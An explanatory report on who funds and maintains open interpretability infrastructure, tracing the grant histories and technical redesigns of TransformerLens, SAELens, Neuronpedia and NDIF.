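# Who pays for open interpretability tools and shared research infrastructure

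## What the shared tools do and why paying for them is hard

Interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour from its internal computations. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms them layer by layer, and turns the result back into text. Interpretability researchers study the numbers in between, hoping to predict, monitor or correct what the model does. Most use software, trained components and computing that others provide for free, rather than building their own tools from scratch. Charitable donors, government and AI companies fund these shared resources, which also depend on a good deal of unpaid work.

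The research needs an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. *The Fabric*, an introduction to the publicly funded National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) computing service, contrasts such models with commercial chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, whose users send text and get text back but cannot see or change the steps in between.

### One experiment, from loading to lookup

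Gemma 2 2B is a small open-weight model from Google. Suppose a researcher loads it with TransformerLens, a free code library, and gives it the unfinished sentence "The most iconic structure on Earth is". For each token (a word or a piece of one), every layer of the model produces a vector of 2,304 numbers. These vectors are activations, which are numbers or vectors that a model computes internally while processing an input.

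A hook is a point in a model's code where a researcher can read or change activations as the model runs. TransformerLens' *The Hook System* describes a step at a named position, such as `blocks.20.hook_resid_post` for the activation leaving layer 20. By default, the step passes its input along unchanged. If the researcher attaches a function there, the function receives the activation, and whatever it returns replaces the activation. If it returns nothing, the run continues as before.

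Reading the activation takes one line of code, and changing it takes three or four. The researcher might set part of it to zero or swap in the activation from a different prompt. The model then continues from the edited activation and may finish the sentence differently. If it does, and the prompt and random seed were held fixed, the edit caused the difference. The researcher can then conclude that the activation mattered, but not yet what it represented.

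That is harder, because on the standard view the 2,304 numbers seldom mean anything one at a time. A single one tends to respond to many unrelated concepts, probably because the model has more concepts to represent than numbers to hold them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active items from a large dictionary. Each item is a latent (many authors write "feature"), and it often matches a concept that a person can name. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, give the arithmetic. For an activation *h*,

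$$z = f(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$$

The left-hand equation turns *h* into *z*, a much longer list with no negative entries. The right-hand equation approximates *h* from *z*. Training adjusts the matrices *W* and the offsets *b* until the approximation is close to *h*, usually with a penalty that keeps most of *z* at zero. Google has released SAEs for Gemma 2 2B whose *z* has 16,384 entries, and SAELens, another free library, can load and apply one in a few lines of code.

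Suppose latent number 3124 is among the few active at layer 20. Neuronpedia, a public website, has a page for it, with an address that gives the model, the layer and SAE set, and the latent's number. According to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, such pages show the texts that activate the latent most strongly, a box for trying other texts, and often an explanation that a language model wrote after reading the examples. Visitors can also strengthen or weaken the latent. The default method in Neuronpedia's *Steering* adds the latent's vector, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the activations while the model writes, and the site shows the ordinary and altered continuations together. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which strengthening a latent for cats steers the model's reply toward cats.

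SAEs never rebuild an activation exactly, and Hanna and colleagues say that how best to check the machine-written labels is still an open question. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite a test on GPT-4 in which researchers replaced real activations with the output of a 16-million-latent dictionary. The model then predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computation. Sharkey and colleagues call SAEs and their relatives the most popular methods of their type but say that better ones may exist, so anyone who pays for SAEs is paying for tools that the field could abandon in a few years.

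A transcoder, one of those relatives, uses the same two equations but imitates a model component by predicting the component's output from its input. Researchers can then trace computation through the transcoder from one latent to the next. This produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which latents influenced other latents and the output on one prompt.

### Which of these can run out

The experiment used four kinds of shared resource. TransformerLens and SAELens are code libraries. The SAE is a trained component, a file of numbers that took computing time to produce. Neuronpedia's pages are a hosted website with data. The steered text came from hosted computing, in which a GPU, the type of processor that runs large models, does the work for a visitor who may not own one. Neuronpedia supplies both the pages and the computing, but an increase in visitors affects the two very differently.

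Economists call something a public good if one person can use it without leaving less for others, and if it is hard to exclude users. A code library comes close, because one more download costs almost nothing and leaves no less for other users. The makers of a library could choose to exclude people by selling it, but SAELens carries the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and alter the code, and nobody can recall those copies afterwards.

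An SAE is just as cheap to copy, but training one is expensive. The method requires a separate network for every layer studied, and Sharkey and colleagues note that this network typically has more parameters than the layer it describes. In the Gemma example, the two matrices for a single layer hold about 75 million numbers (2 × 2,304 × 16,384). A programmer can update a library to handle a new model, but a new model generally needs newly trained SAEs, so Neuronpedia lists separate sets for Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and Gemma 4.

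A website that hosts data is only partly a public good. In March 2025, Neuronpedia's creator, Johnny Lin, released its code and more than four terabytes of its data, and invited readers to run their own copies (Lin, 2025, *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*). The data is therefore close to a public good, but the server that delivers it is not, and Neuronpedia offers bulk downloads partly to spare the server from large numbers of small requests (Neuronpedia, *API and Exports*).

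Hosted computing fails the first half of the definition because GPU time used for one person's experiment is unavailable to anyone else. NDIF eases this limit by keeping large models loaded and letting many people run short tasks, some lasting a fraction of a second, on the same copy, so that no one has to load a giant model alone. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) presents this service and nnsight, the free library researchers use to access it. Faster software also helps. Lin (2026) reports in *Introducing* that Neuronpedia's new engine processes more than 40 times as much text as a standard library does on one large model, which allows the site to raise its usage limits and host bigger models.

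But both services still have limits that could be loosened. Neuronpedia allows 240 steering requests an hour and stores past results so that reloading a page uses no GPU time. Anyone can run nnsight on their own hardware, but NDIF reserves computing funded by the US National Science Foundation (NSF) for educational and research users with an American affiliation or collaborator. It is unclear how strictly NDIF applies this rule, since its *Get Started* describes all the hosted models as open for public use.

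### Why the users do not simply pay

Suppose a library's upkeep, meaning the continuing work and computing that keep it usable after its release, costs $100,000 a year, and the library saves each of 1,000 researchers time worth $500 a year. Together they gain $500,000, five times the cost, so the library is worth keeping. But a researcher who paid for it alone would spend $100,000 to get $500.

If all 1,000 researchers paid $100, each would come out $400 ahead. But a researcher who doesn't pay can still use the library as long as enough others pay, and comes out $500 ahead, so all 1,000 have a reason not to pay. A compulsory fee would fix this, but it would wastefully exclude some people who would benefit. A student who stood to gain $60 from the library would not pay $100 for it, even though one more user costs nothing.

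The problem would go away if a single company's staff gained $150,000 a year from the library. The company would then have reason to pay the whole bill itself, and the other users would benefit for free. Much open software exists for a similar but more modest reason: someone writes a tool for their own project and finds that sharing it takes little extra work. This motive supports the first version better than later maintenance, because the author may stop needing the tool when the project ends, while other users still need it.

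The example also leaves out people who never use the software. Many of the tools' developers hope that interpretability will make AI safer. If they are right, most of the benefit goes to the general public, and no one can charge the public for it.

### What there is to pay for, and who might

The costs are the first build, the computation for training components such as SAEs, hosting, and upkeep. The first build can take more work than it seems to, even when the program already works. Before releasing Neuronpedia's code, Lin put most major changes on hold for two months to clean up and document it. Upkeep is less visible and has no natural end. TransformerLens now covers more than 9,000 models in over 50 architecture families, and a new family can need its own adapter. Mistakes can be hard to see because a library can return a slightly wrong activation without crashing and spoil someone's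 result. While checking the new engine against other software on more than 50 models, Lin's team found several errors in the other programs and helped to fix them.

Coding agents now make a first build much cheaper than it was when most of these tools began. Lin's team, for example, wrote the engine with AI assistance that it directed and checked. Agents reduce the costs of hosting and training computation much less, because the expense there is the GPUs.

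Five sorts of payer might cover the bills:

- Philanthropic funders in this field mostly want to reduce the dangers of advanced AI, and they judge a tool by whether it speeds up that research.
- Governments pay for national research capacity; NSF justified its grant for NDIF by the need of US researchers to study models too large for them to run.
- Companies pay for what their own research or products require, as when Goodfire, an interpretability company, adapted existing software to study a trillion-parameter model, and they share the results when that brings them reputation, recruits or outside work on their models.
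- Universities pay salaries and stipends for research and teaching, which suits a new tool with a paper attached better than the fifth year of bug fixes.
- Volunteers work for the experience, for their own projects or for the cause, and SAELens' *Training and Analyzing Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)* says that many of its contributors want to protect humanity from risks posed by AI.

These motives overlap in practice, and several payers often support one tool. Neuronpedia names charitable funds and Anthropic among its backers.

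### What filling a gap would mean

The public-good argument implies that shared tools will get too little money, but not that a particular grant filled the gap. A grant did so only if, without it, the tool would not have existed, or would have arrived later, worked less well or stayed closed to outsiders. Nobody can directly observe what would have happened without the grant.

Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team, because he was frustrated with the open software then available. TransformerLens credits Garcon, an internal Anthropic tool, as the main inspiration for its core features. Anthropic had therefore already paid for a tool of this kind, but independent researchers lacked a version they could use. A count of existing tools would have missed this gap in access.

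Researchers would probably have had open software for attribution graphs, however, even if one of its two backers had stayed out. When Hanna and colleagues began circuit-tracer, as part of a fellowship programme that Anthropic runs, there was no public implementation of the method. By the time they published, there were two, because EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, had released its own at about the same time. With only one backer, the available software would perhaps have been less capable, since circuit-tracer handles models of up to 14 billion parameters, against 2 billion for earlier open software. That difference can justify a grant, but it matters much less than whether researchers have a tool at all.

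If a second funder would otherwise have paid for the same tool, the first funder's grant freed that money for something else. The grant's real effect then depends on what the second funder did with the money.

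## TransformerLens: a library kept up by small grants to individuals

Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens in 2022 for his own research. Others have maintained it since then, and the known funding for their work consists of small grants to individuals. Some of those grants do not mention the library.

### What Nanda left behind at Anthropic

Nanda had used Garcon at Anthropic and helped write it. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explains that the tool let researchers work with models too large for one machine. With a small model, a researcher can attach hooks in a notebook on one machine. Anthropic's largest models did not fit on one machine, and there was no obvious way to extend the notebook method across several.

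With Garcon, a researcher typed one command to start a server that held the model, then connected to it from a notebook and attached functions to named points in the model, much as TransformerLens users do with hooks. Because the functions ran on the server, a researcher looking for the ten words that most strongly activated a neuron could send millions of examples through the model and get back only those ten, rather than every activation.

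Garcon took only about 1,000 lines of code, and Anthropic came to use it for nearly all its interpretability work. But it relied on the company's existing systems for running models on many GPUs. Elhage and colleagues offered to share their experience with other labs, but warned that the code was very specific to Anthropic's models and infrastructure. Even a free copy would have been of little use to researchers without such infrastructure, so they needed a different tool.

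The open software that frustrated Nanda after he left was good for using or training models but offered very little for looking inside them. His note in TransformerLens adds that many important problems needed only a small model and a Colab notebook, which runs in a browser on Google's computers. He could therefore borrow Garcon's interface and do without its servers. (nnsight and NDIF later took on the problem of very large models.)

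Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave Nanda $70,000 for independent research on interpretability while he was an independent researcher. Its description of the grant doesn't mention software, but the money may well have paid for some of the work on TransformerLens. When Filan (2023) interviewed him for a podcast that February, he was still working independently and producing resources to help the field grow. Open Philanthropy was backing a researcher, though, and would presumably have given him the same amount if he had written no library, so TransformerLens is better seen as a by-product of his research than as something Open Philanthropy chose to fund.

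Nanda went on to lead the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, and by 2025 he had not been involved in the library for some time.

### Paying an engineer to look after it

The next known funding came from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a donor-supported fund that EA Funds is now closing. LTFF made small grants, many of them to individuals working on AI safety. A report by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues on its grants from May 2023 to March 2024 lists $50,000 in August 2023 for Bryce Meyer, a software engineer with almost 15 years' experience, to build and improve open-source interpretability tools for safety researchers.

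This grant is sometimes dated April 2023. However, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *April 2023*, do not name Meyer among LTFF's grantees up to the end of that month, so August is more likely to be right. Either way, the grant came well before Meyer took over TransformerLens. In *TransformerLens 2.0*, he says he did so in April 2024, after a conversation with Joseph Bloom, whom the library's citation lists as co-author alongside Nanda. He also says he had become more involved in AI safety over the previous nine months, or since about the time of the grant. LTFF seems to have funded a newcomer who later became the library's maintainer.

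Such grants were hard to get at the time. LTFF was short of money, and its standard for funding was highest around September 2023. Over the 11 months that Zhang and colleagues cover, it accepted roughly one in five applications.

When Meyer started, contributors had already submitted many of the fixes and additions the library needed as pull requests (proposed code changes), and many had waited a long time for a reply. Within a month, Meyer and other contributors had dealt with all of them. They merged about 30, from around 20 people, which added support for models such as Mixtral and Llama 3. So the library had lacked someone with the time and authority to review code more than it had lacked people willing to write it, and paying one reviewer could put a good deal of unpaid work to use.

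Other jobs were less likely to attract a volunteer and seem unlikely to lead to a research paper. Meyer split up a file that had grown to nearly 3,000 lines, with 18 interdependent components in no particular order. Earlier releases had renamed parts of the library without warning, so code written for version 1.0 might fail on version 1.17. Meyer adopted a rule that such changes must wait for a new major version.

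Meyer began part-time and hoped to work on the library full-time for at least a year. LTFF reportedly gave him a further $90,000 in April 2024, the month he took over. The list from Zhang and colleagues stops at the end of March, so it can't be used to check that grant. If the date is right, this was probably the first substantial funding for the library's upkeep.

Open Philanthropy provided about 45% of LTFF's money in 2022, and from mid-2023 it added two dollars for each dollar from small donors, up to $3.5 million. Some of Meyer's first grant therefore probably came from Open Philanthropy, although LTFF's managers chose the recipient.

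Grantees often bore part of the cost themselves by accepting lower pay. According to Bergal and colleagues, LTFF commonly aimed to pay about 70% of what a person would earn in industry, especially if the person was new and unproven, and it provided no health insurance or office. Nothing public shows how LTFF set the amounts it granted Meyer, but if it followed its usual practice, the income he gave up made him in effect one of the library's larger donors.

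LTFF was also becoming stricter about interpretability grants, because it thought other organisations had begun to fund and hire in the area. That is a good reason to be choosier about research but a weaker one to cut support for shared tools, since a company that hires ten interpretability researchers may add ten users to a library but no maintainers.

### Why each new model took so much work

The biggest problem Meyer inherited was in the library's design. An open-weight model comes as a file of parameters with code for using them. Most researchers get both through Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and maintains a standard library of model code. Versions 1 and 2 of TransformerLens took the parameters but ran them through their own transformer code, which had identically named hooks for every model. A researcher could write an experiment once and run it on any supported model.

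The price was that someone had to fit every new architecture into that one transformer. A programmer had to:

1. work out how the new design differed from the library's version;
2. add whatever was missing;
3. convert the parameters to the library's format;
4. check that the result produced the same logits as the original (logits are the scores that a model gives to each possible next token).

Adding support for a model could be fiddly, as it was with the OLMo models. The change history in GitCode's *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*, a copy of the project's code, shows contributors correcting one small difference after another. OLMo 2 rescales its activations after each main step, so they had to move that operation. The related OLMoE needed extra rescaling inside its attention layers and no marker at the start of the text. At least six people worked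 on this, and a missed detail could easily have gone unnoticed.

In his first weeks Meyer spoke to about a dozen users, and missing models were among their most common complaints. He expected the problem to get much worse as companies released more models. He described three possible solutions: a general wrapper around Hugging Face's models, plug-ins that would let outsiders publish support for new models themselves, and a more flexible way of configuring the existing transformer. He doubted that any of them would be the final solution, but the wrapper became that solution after two years.

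Programmers call this sort of problem technical debt, meaning that a design saves effort at the start but requires more later. Short grants are poorly suited to fixing it. An engineer with six months of funding can add several models and show the funder a list, but a redesign may not be ready for users to rely on when the money runs out.

### The $30,000 appeal

By 2025 Meyer had a working proof of concept for the wrapper, called TransformerBridge, and needed money to finish it. He asked for $30,000 on Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects. Of this, $10,000 would pay Meyer for two months, which he thought would be enough to reach a beta version. Another $3,000 would go to Fabian, a mentee who had contributed to the library over the previous year. The full amount would let Meyer manage the library for the rest of 2025.

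If the $10,000 was for full-time work, it came to $60,000 a year. Even if that was 70% of a market salary, as LTFF might have assumed, the full salary would be about $86,000, which is low for an American software engineer with Meyer's experience.

Nanda gave $13,000, which exactly matches the two named items. The payment, listed in Manifund's *Neel Nanda*, was a regrant, which is a grant an individual makes from a budget provided by a donor. Manifund gives each of its regrantors at least $100,000 and encourages them to make small grants quickly.

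Nanda had also suggested that Meyer apply, and he disclosed a conflict of interest. He had created TransformerLens, and several of his projects would benefit from the new version, though he said he would not gain financially. The conflict seems mild, because Nanda had often heard users complain about the problem Meyer proposed to fix, and other people who relied on the library supported the appeal. One of them, Callum McDougall, said TransformerLens had been invaluable in creating ARENA, a course whose interpretability tutorials use the library throughout.

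The episode shows how much depended on one person. The library's creator happened to control a grant budget, knew what users were complaining about, and knew whom to ask. A library whose author had moved to another field would have had no such funder. The $13,000 was about 2% of the roughly $587,000 that Nanda has given through Manifund, and less than a quarter of what he gave one project for four to six months of research on improving SAEs.

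It is unclear who paid for the rest of 2025. Austin Chen added what he called a small donation. Later, with version 3 in beta, Meyer reported that full-time development was funded until the end of the year, but he did not say by whom. Nanda's account on Manifund shows no second payment. Other donors to the appeal may have made up the difference, or a funder may have paid Meyer directly.

Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali, who supported the appeal, gave the best public indication of how many people use TransformerLens. While urging people to donate, he wrote that more than 500 public GitHub repositories depended on the package, including some from Meta's research arm and from the AI safety organisations Redwood Research, METR and Apollo Research. The count is a rough guide at best, because it includes abandoned projects and misses private code inside companies.

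Still, it allows a rough comparison with the cost. LTFF's $50,000, the reported $90,000 and Nanda's $13,000 add up to $153,000, or about $300 per repository, which is roughly a day's pay for a researcher. The benefit to compare with this is the time saved by having a maintained library instead of the one Nanda left, which people could have kept using for older models. A researcher who wanted a newer model could easily have spent more than a day adding it without help, so the grants look like good value, even if the undisclosed money for 2025 doubled the total.

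### How version 3.0 works

Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, announced the finished redesign on 17 April 2026. The library now leaves Hugging Face's code in place and runs it. Each architecture has an adapter, a short description of which part of that code does what: which part is the embedding that turns tokens into vectors, which parts are the attention layers, and so on. The library uses the adapter to put hooks in equivalent places in every model. A researcher sees little of this, because only the loading line has to change:

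```python
# Version 2: put GPT-2's parameters into the library's own transformer
model = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("gpt2")

# Version 3: run Hugging Face's GPT-2 and attach hooks to it
model = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2")

# Either version: run the model and keep its activations
logits, cache = model.run_with_cache("Hello world")
```

However, the activations in `cache` can differ between versions 2 and 3. When version 2 loaded a model, it converted the parameters into a form that made some analyses simpler, while version 3 keeps the original parameters. Calling `enable_compatibility_mode()` restores the version 2 behavior. Someone who upgrades and repeats an old experiment without it may get different numbers from the same model and prompt.

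Version 3.0 launched with support for 48 architectures and about 9,000 models. Version 2 handled some 200 models, so the model count rose about 45-fold, but this overstates the improvement. Version 2 already covered roughly two dozen architecture families at its launch, so the variety of designs only about doubled. Much of the remaining increase probably comes from the many Hugging Face models that share an architecture and can now use the same adapter. For a researcher who wants to study a new kind of model, the more important change is that support now requires an adapter instead of a rewrite.

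The library can also support a model that no one has tested. The new version comes with checks that compare each adapter's output with that of the original Hugging Face model, but running them on a very large model takes expensive hardware. In mid-2026, contributors writing adapters with help from Anthropic's Claude tested the one for MiniMax-M2 on a tiny stand-in. They listed the real models, which have more than 100 billion parameters, as still needing verification on bigger machines. The outputs matched exactly on the stand-in, which is good evidence that the adapter is right, but errors that appear only at full size could remain. The project could use computing time for these checks as well as money for an engineer's salary.

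The redesigned version 3.0 launched without an equivalent to version 2's option for splitting a model across several GPUs. Contributors had added one by the summer.

### A new maintainer with no known funder

Meyer needed to step back before the release, so Jonah Larson, a software engineer with ten years' experience, became primary maintainer in February 2026. Meyer had introduced Larson to TransformerLens when they worked together in an earlier job. Larson began following the redesign in the summer of 2025 and contributing to it that autumn. He credits Meyer with much of the design and with helping him finish it.

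Larson does not say why Meyer stepped back. The funding Meyer had announced ran to the end of 2025, so the money may have run out, but he may equally have had personal reasons or a better offer. The overlap of several months was fortunate, because someone arriving in February without knowing the new design would have had to learn it before finishing it. The overlap came about through a personal connection, as Meyer's appointment had, and no funder appears to have planned for a successor.

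No public record seems to show who pays Larson, or whether anyone does. He may be working unpaid or under an unannounced arrangement. Since the release, he has continued to review other people's changes and has set out plans for another year of work. He plans to improve support for models that are not pure transformers and tools for people who write adapters. He also plans to eventually remove the version 2 loader, and anyone still using it will then have to update their code.

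## SAELens and Neuronpedia: one nonprofit with many donors

Joseph Bloom, one of the earlier maintainers of TransformerLens, had moved on to sparse autoencoders by the time Bryce Meyer took over the library in April 2024. He had written code for training them, which became SAELens, and was working with Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, to put the results on Lin's website, Neuronpedia. A nonprofit called Decode Research now looks after both. At least nine organisations have supported the tools or the people who made them, but no amount is known for five of them.

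### How a latent gets its own page

SAELens trains SAEs and also loads ones trained by others. Bloom's first public set, from early 2024, was for GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model that can just about run without a GPU. In a progress report on Manifund, he gives examples of what a latent can respond to, such as words beginning with M or phrases associated with northern England and Scotland.

Before training, this latent is only a row of random numbers in $W_{enc}$, which determines when it is active, and a column in $W_{dec}$, which is the vector it adds to the rebuilt activation. SAELens runs a large amount of text through GPT-2 small, collects the activations at one layer, and repeatedly adjusts the matrices to reduce a loss such as

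$$L = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activation. The second is a charge for every active latent, at a rate λ that the researcher chooses. Northern English and Scottish phrases presumably shift GPT-2's activations in a similar direction. A latent that adds this direction reduces the error on all of them and incurs the charge only when one appears, so training tends to produce such latents without anyone naming the concept in advance. (Many newer SAEs drop the charge and simply limit how many latents can be active at once.)

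Bloom estimated that training one SAE on GPT-2 small took 12 hours on a GPU costing $3 an hour, so a set of 12 would cost about $400. He called this a lower bound, because researchers have to repeat the training with different settings, and larger models cost more. He thought he might need two to five times his computing budget of $10,000 a year.

The trained latent is identified only by a number. Decode's software runs more text through the model and the SAE to collect the examples that a language model needs to write an explanation of the latent. It also measures how often the latent is active and which next tokens it makes more likely. Lin says on his Manifund page that the early site scored these explanations with OpenAI's method, in which a simulator predicts the latent's activations from the explanation and the score depends on how well the predictions match the real activations.

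All this appears on the latent's page, or dashboard. Visitors can find the page by typing "Scottish dialect", which the site compares with the written explanations, or by entering a sentence, which the site runs through the model to see which latents respond most. For some newer models, visitors can also trace a prompt through an attribution graph in the browser and open the pages of the latents in it.

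Bloom's set needed about 295,000 dashboards, or nearly 25,000 for each SAE. In a funding application on Manifund, Lin argued that if one site produced and stored dashboards for everyone, many research groups wouldn't have to.

### Grants that ended up paying for something else

The two men's first known grants came from Manifund in July 2023. Austin Chen of Manifund gave Neuronpedia $2,500 after seeing a finished demonstration. He called the grant retroactive and estimated that the three or four weeks of engineering behind the demonstration would have cost $10,000 to $20,000 on the open market.

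Manifund lists its July 2023 grant to Bloom as $25,000, but Bloom's account on the site shows $51,400, from two donations of $25,000 and six small ones. He names Marcus and Dylan as his two main funders, so the $25,000 figure is probably the share from Marcus Abramovitch, a Manifund regrantor.

Both grants were for earlier projects, not the tools they are now remembered for. Neuronpedia was then a game in which players explained what the neurons of GPT-2 small responded to. Bloom was studying models trained on records of an agent's moves in a small grid world. After about four months, the work was going more slowly than he had hoped, so he asked his two main funders whether he could switch to SAEs, and they agreed. Neel Nanda also supported the change and supervised him through MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

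A second grant followed the same path. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) lists $52,000 for "Bloom's Trajectory Models Study" from Lightspeed Grants, a programme funded mainly by the investor Jaan Tallinn. Bloom expected the grant to support six more months of work, and by then he was working on SAEs. If a funder had held him to his original plan, he would have produced a better study of grid worlds but would not have built SAELens.

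Lin reports that players of his game submitted more than 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. Early on, a visitor to his Manifund page had asked why the network could not produce the explanations itself. Lin replied that the machine-written ones weren't very good, which was fair in 2023 but became less so as language models improved. He later gave another reason for closing the game, that it served only one part of one research question. In early 2024, at Bloom's suggestion, he turned the site into a research platform, and in March he launched an interface that let other people's programs use it.

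By then his funding had run out. Soon after the $2,500, Neuronpedia had won a $25,000 grant from "EV", presumably Effective Ventures, the charity that housed LTFF and other funds. This seems to be the three-month grant Lin was living on in 2023. When the grant ran low, he spent his own money on servers, and by 9 February 2024 he was paying for everything himself.

He asked donors on Manifund for $250,000 to cover a year. Servers and databases cost $3,000 to $5,000 a month, less than a quarter of the total. The rest was for his living costs, contractors and about $90,000 in tax. He was working more than 70 hours a week and doing all the programming, design, user support and fundraising. He described the sum as close to the minimum and said $500,000 would be ideal. His account shows no donation after Chen's $2,500, so the appeal apparently raised nothing on Manifund.

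### The institutions that stepped in

A few days before that February update, Lin had applied to LTFF and to Superalignment Fast Grants, an OpenAI programme for outside safety research. According to Manifund, both gave him money, and he confirmed the LTFF grant. Neither he nor Manifund gives an amount. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) do not include Neuronpedia among the LTFF grants they discuss in detail in *May 2023 to March 2024*. They also note that 13 grantees, who received about $530,000 in total, asked to be left out of LTFF's public reports, so a grant's absence from those reports is weak evidence that it was not made.

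| Funder | Recipient | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifund (Chen) | Neuronpedia | July 2023 | $2,500 |
| Manifund donors | Bloom | 2023 | $51,400 |
| Effective Ventures | Neuronpedia | 2023 | $25,000 |
| Lightspeed Grants | Bloom | Late 2023 | $52,000 |
| LTFF | Neuronpedia | 2024 | No amount found |
| OpenAI | Neuronpedia | After February 2024 | No amount found |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Decode Research | Late 2024 | $133,000 recommended |
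| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Neuronpedia | By March 2025 | No amount found |
| Open Philanthropy | Neuronpedia | By autumn 2026 | No amount found |
| Anthropic | Neuronpedia | By autumn 2026 | No amount found |

The known amounts total about $264,000 over a year and a half. Half of this comes from one recommendation in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). The fund advises Tallinn on his giving. Each evaluator estimates how much good an extra dollar would do at each applicant, and an algorithm turns the estimates into recommended amounts. For Decode, the six main-track evaluators accounted for $86,000, and a simulated average of the evaluators added $47,000.

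The recommendation was for general support, so Decode could spend it on bug fixes and server bills. However, $133,000 would have covered only about six months of the budget Lin had drawn up for himself, and by then Decode had three people. Decode does not appear in the following year's list, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), even though the total recommended rose from $19 million to $34 million. Decode may not have applied, and the list covers most but not all of the recommendations.

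The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) pools money from several donors and aims to act quickly. Manifund's *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund* lists more than $30 million raised and over 150 grants committed. The money that went through Manifund averages about $100,000 per project, but projects differ too much for that average to be a useful estimate of Neuronpedia's share.

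Open Philanthropy and Anthropic probably became supporters later. Lin mentioned neither when he thanked his supporters in March 2025, but both are now on the site's home page. Neuronpedia announced its first collaboration with Anthropic in June 2025. It is unclear whether Anthropic has given cash, computing or staff time, or how much.

In return for its support, Anthropic's researchers can publish a method and have a working public demonstration without building and hosting a new website. In autumn 2026, five of the nine releases featured on Neuronpedia's home page came from Anthropic or its fellowship programme. The arrangement seems to serve other researchers well so far, although a small team supported by a company might put that company's projects first. Neuronpedia also features releases from Google DeepMind and Fudan University, and outsiders can use the Anthropic methods it hosts.

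### Decode Research and Ashgro

Decode receives its donations through Ashgro Inc., which Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025) names as its fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor is an established charity that accepts money on a project's behalf and handles the legal and financial administration. The arrangement suits a team of two or three, which would otherwise have to set up and run its own charity. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave money to several other AI safety groups through Ashgro in its 2024 round.

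Neuronpedia carries no advertising and has no plans to make money, so it depends on donors. Few of them seem to be ordinary users. The public donation page for Decode names one donor, David Chanin, who works on SAELens. Others may have given anonymously, but having few user donors roughly fits the earlier arithmetic about free tools.

Manifund's *Decode Research compute for generating dashboards*, a request for money to cover the computing needed to put Google's Gemma Scope SAEs on the site, lists Bloom, Lin and Curt Tigges as the team. Bloom has since become head of model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute, and Tigges has also left. According to Manifund's *Support for SAELens and other Decode Research projects*, Tigges had been the main person with a research background, and his departure worried a Manifund regrantor, who asked Chanin to apply for a grant and then funded the request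 in full. The regrantor already admired Chanin's research on SAEs and thought it would complement Lin's engineering.

Here a funder noticed a vacancy and recruited someone to fill it, which apparently did not happen when TransformerLens changed hands. Chanin has also supplied five of the sets of SAEs on Neuronpedia, including those for Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5. A maintainer who regularly trains SAEs is likely to notice quickly when the training library breaks.

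### What the open-source release protected

Until March 2025, Neuronpedia was more fragile than a software library like TransformerLens, which users could have kept running even if every maintainer had quit. If Lin had stopped paying for servers, Neuronpedia would have gone offline, and nobody outside Decode would have had the code to rebuild it.

Since the release, anyone can set up a copy of the site, public or private, and load their own model and SAEs into it, so others could keep it running if Decode could not. Its services can run separately, so a university could keep the web pages and replace the server that runs the models with its own. Someone who invents a new kind of SAE can export its activations and explanations, and Decode will add them to a public store from which other copies can import them.

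Lin also hoped to end the wait for Decode's few engineers, who had to write the code for every collaboration and check it with the researchers. Now the researchers could write the technical part themselves and leave the interface to Decode, and everyone would get the result once it was merged into the main site. But Lin's team would have to change the database more cautiously, because other people's copies might depend on it.

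He thought the biggest risk was that the code was too poorly documented or organised for outsiders to use, and he expected Decode to keep doing most of the work on new collaborations for a while. A successor would also need money for servers and GPUs, and would have to take over the neuronpedia.org domain to keep links in published papers working. The release makes Decode's work much less likely to be lost if its funding ends, but users could still face a long interruption.

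### A site that has changed its subject

In early 2024, Neuronpedia had about 295,000 latents from one small model. By the release, it had 11 models, more than 60 million latents, over 50 million explanations, 3 billion recorded activations and 4 terabytes of data. In autumn 2026, it listed 40 models, counting different versions separately, and more than 5 terabytes of data.

The data grew much more slowly than the number of models. One reason may be that several of the newer methods compute results on request, so they don't need a stored page for every latent. Posts on Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, show how much the work has moved beyond SAEs. In May 2026 Decode added natural language autoencoders, which turn a model's activations into written descriptions. In June it added a browser for more than 36,000 attention heads (the parts of a model that move information between tokens)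 from 37 models. It added the Jacobian lens, another Anthropic method for reading activations, in July and an improved version in October.

On 9 November, Decode announced pages for 8.6 million individual neurons in nine models, with 1.3 million community explanations. This was in a way a return to neurons, Neuronpedia's first subject, on a far larger scale.

Neuronpedia may well outlast SAEs. It has already continued after its game ended and through several changes in what researchers want to look at, because much of what Decode built, such as the search, steering and shareable pages, also works for other methods. General support let the team adapt as research changed, whereas a grant tied to the 2023 plan might have kept it working on the game.

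### How interp-engine affects the cost of hosting

Methods that calculate results on demand rely more heavily on GPUs. On 31 August 2026 Lin released interp-engine, which now runs these calculations for Neuronpedia. It builds on vLLM, a widely used program for running language models quickly for many users at once. Standard vLLM gives researchers access only to the residual stream, the main vector passed from one layer to the next. Lin's team added ways to read and change activations at 34 points, which have the same names in every model from GPT-2 to Gemma 4.

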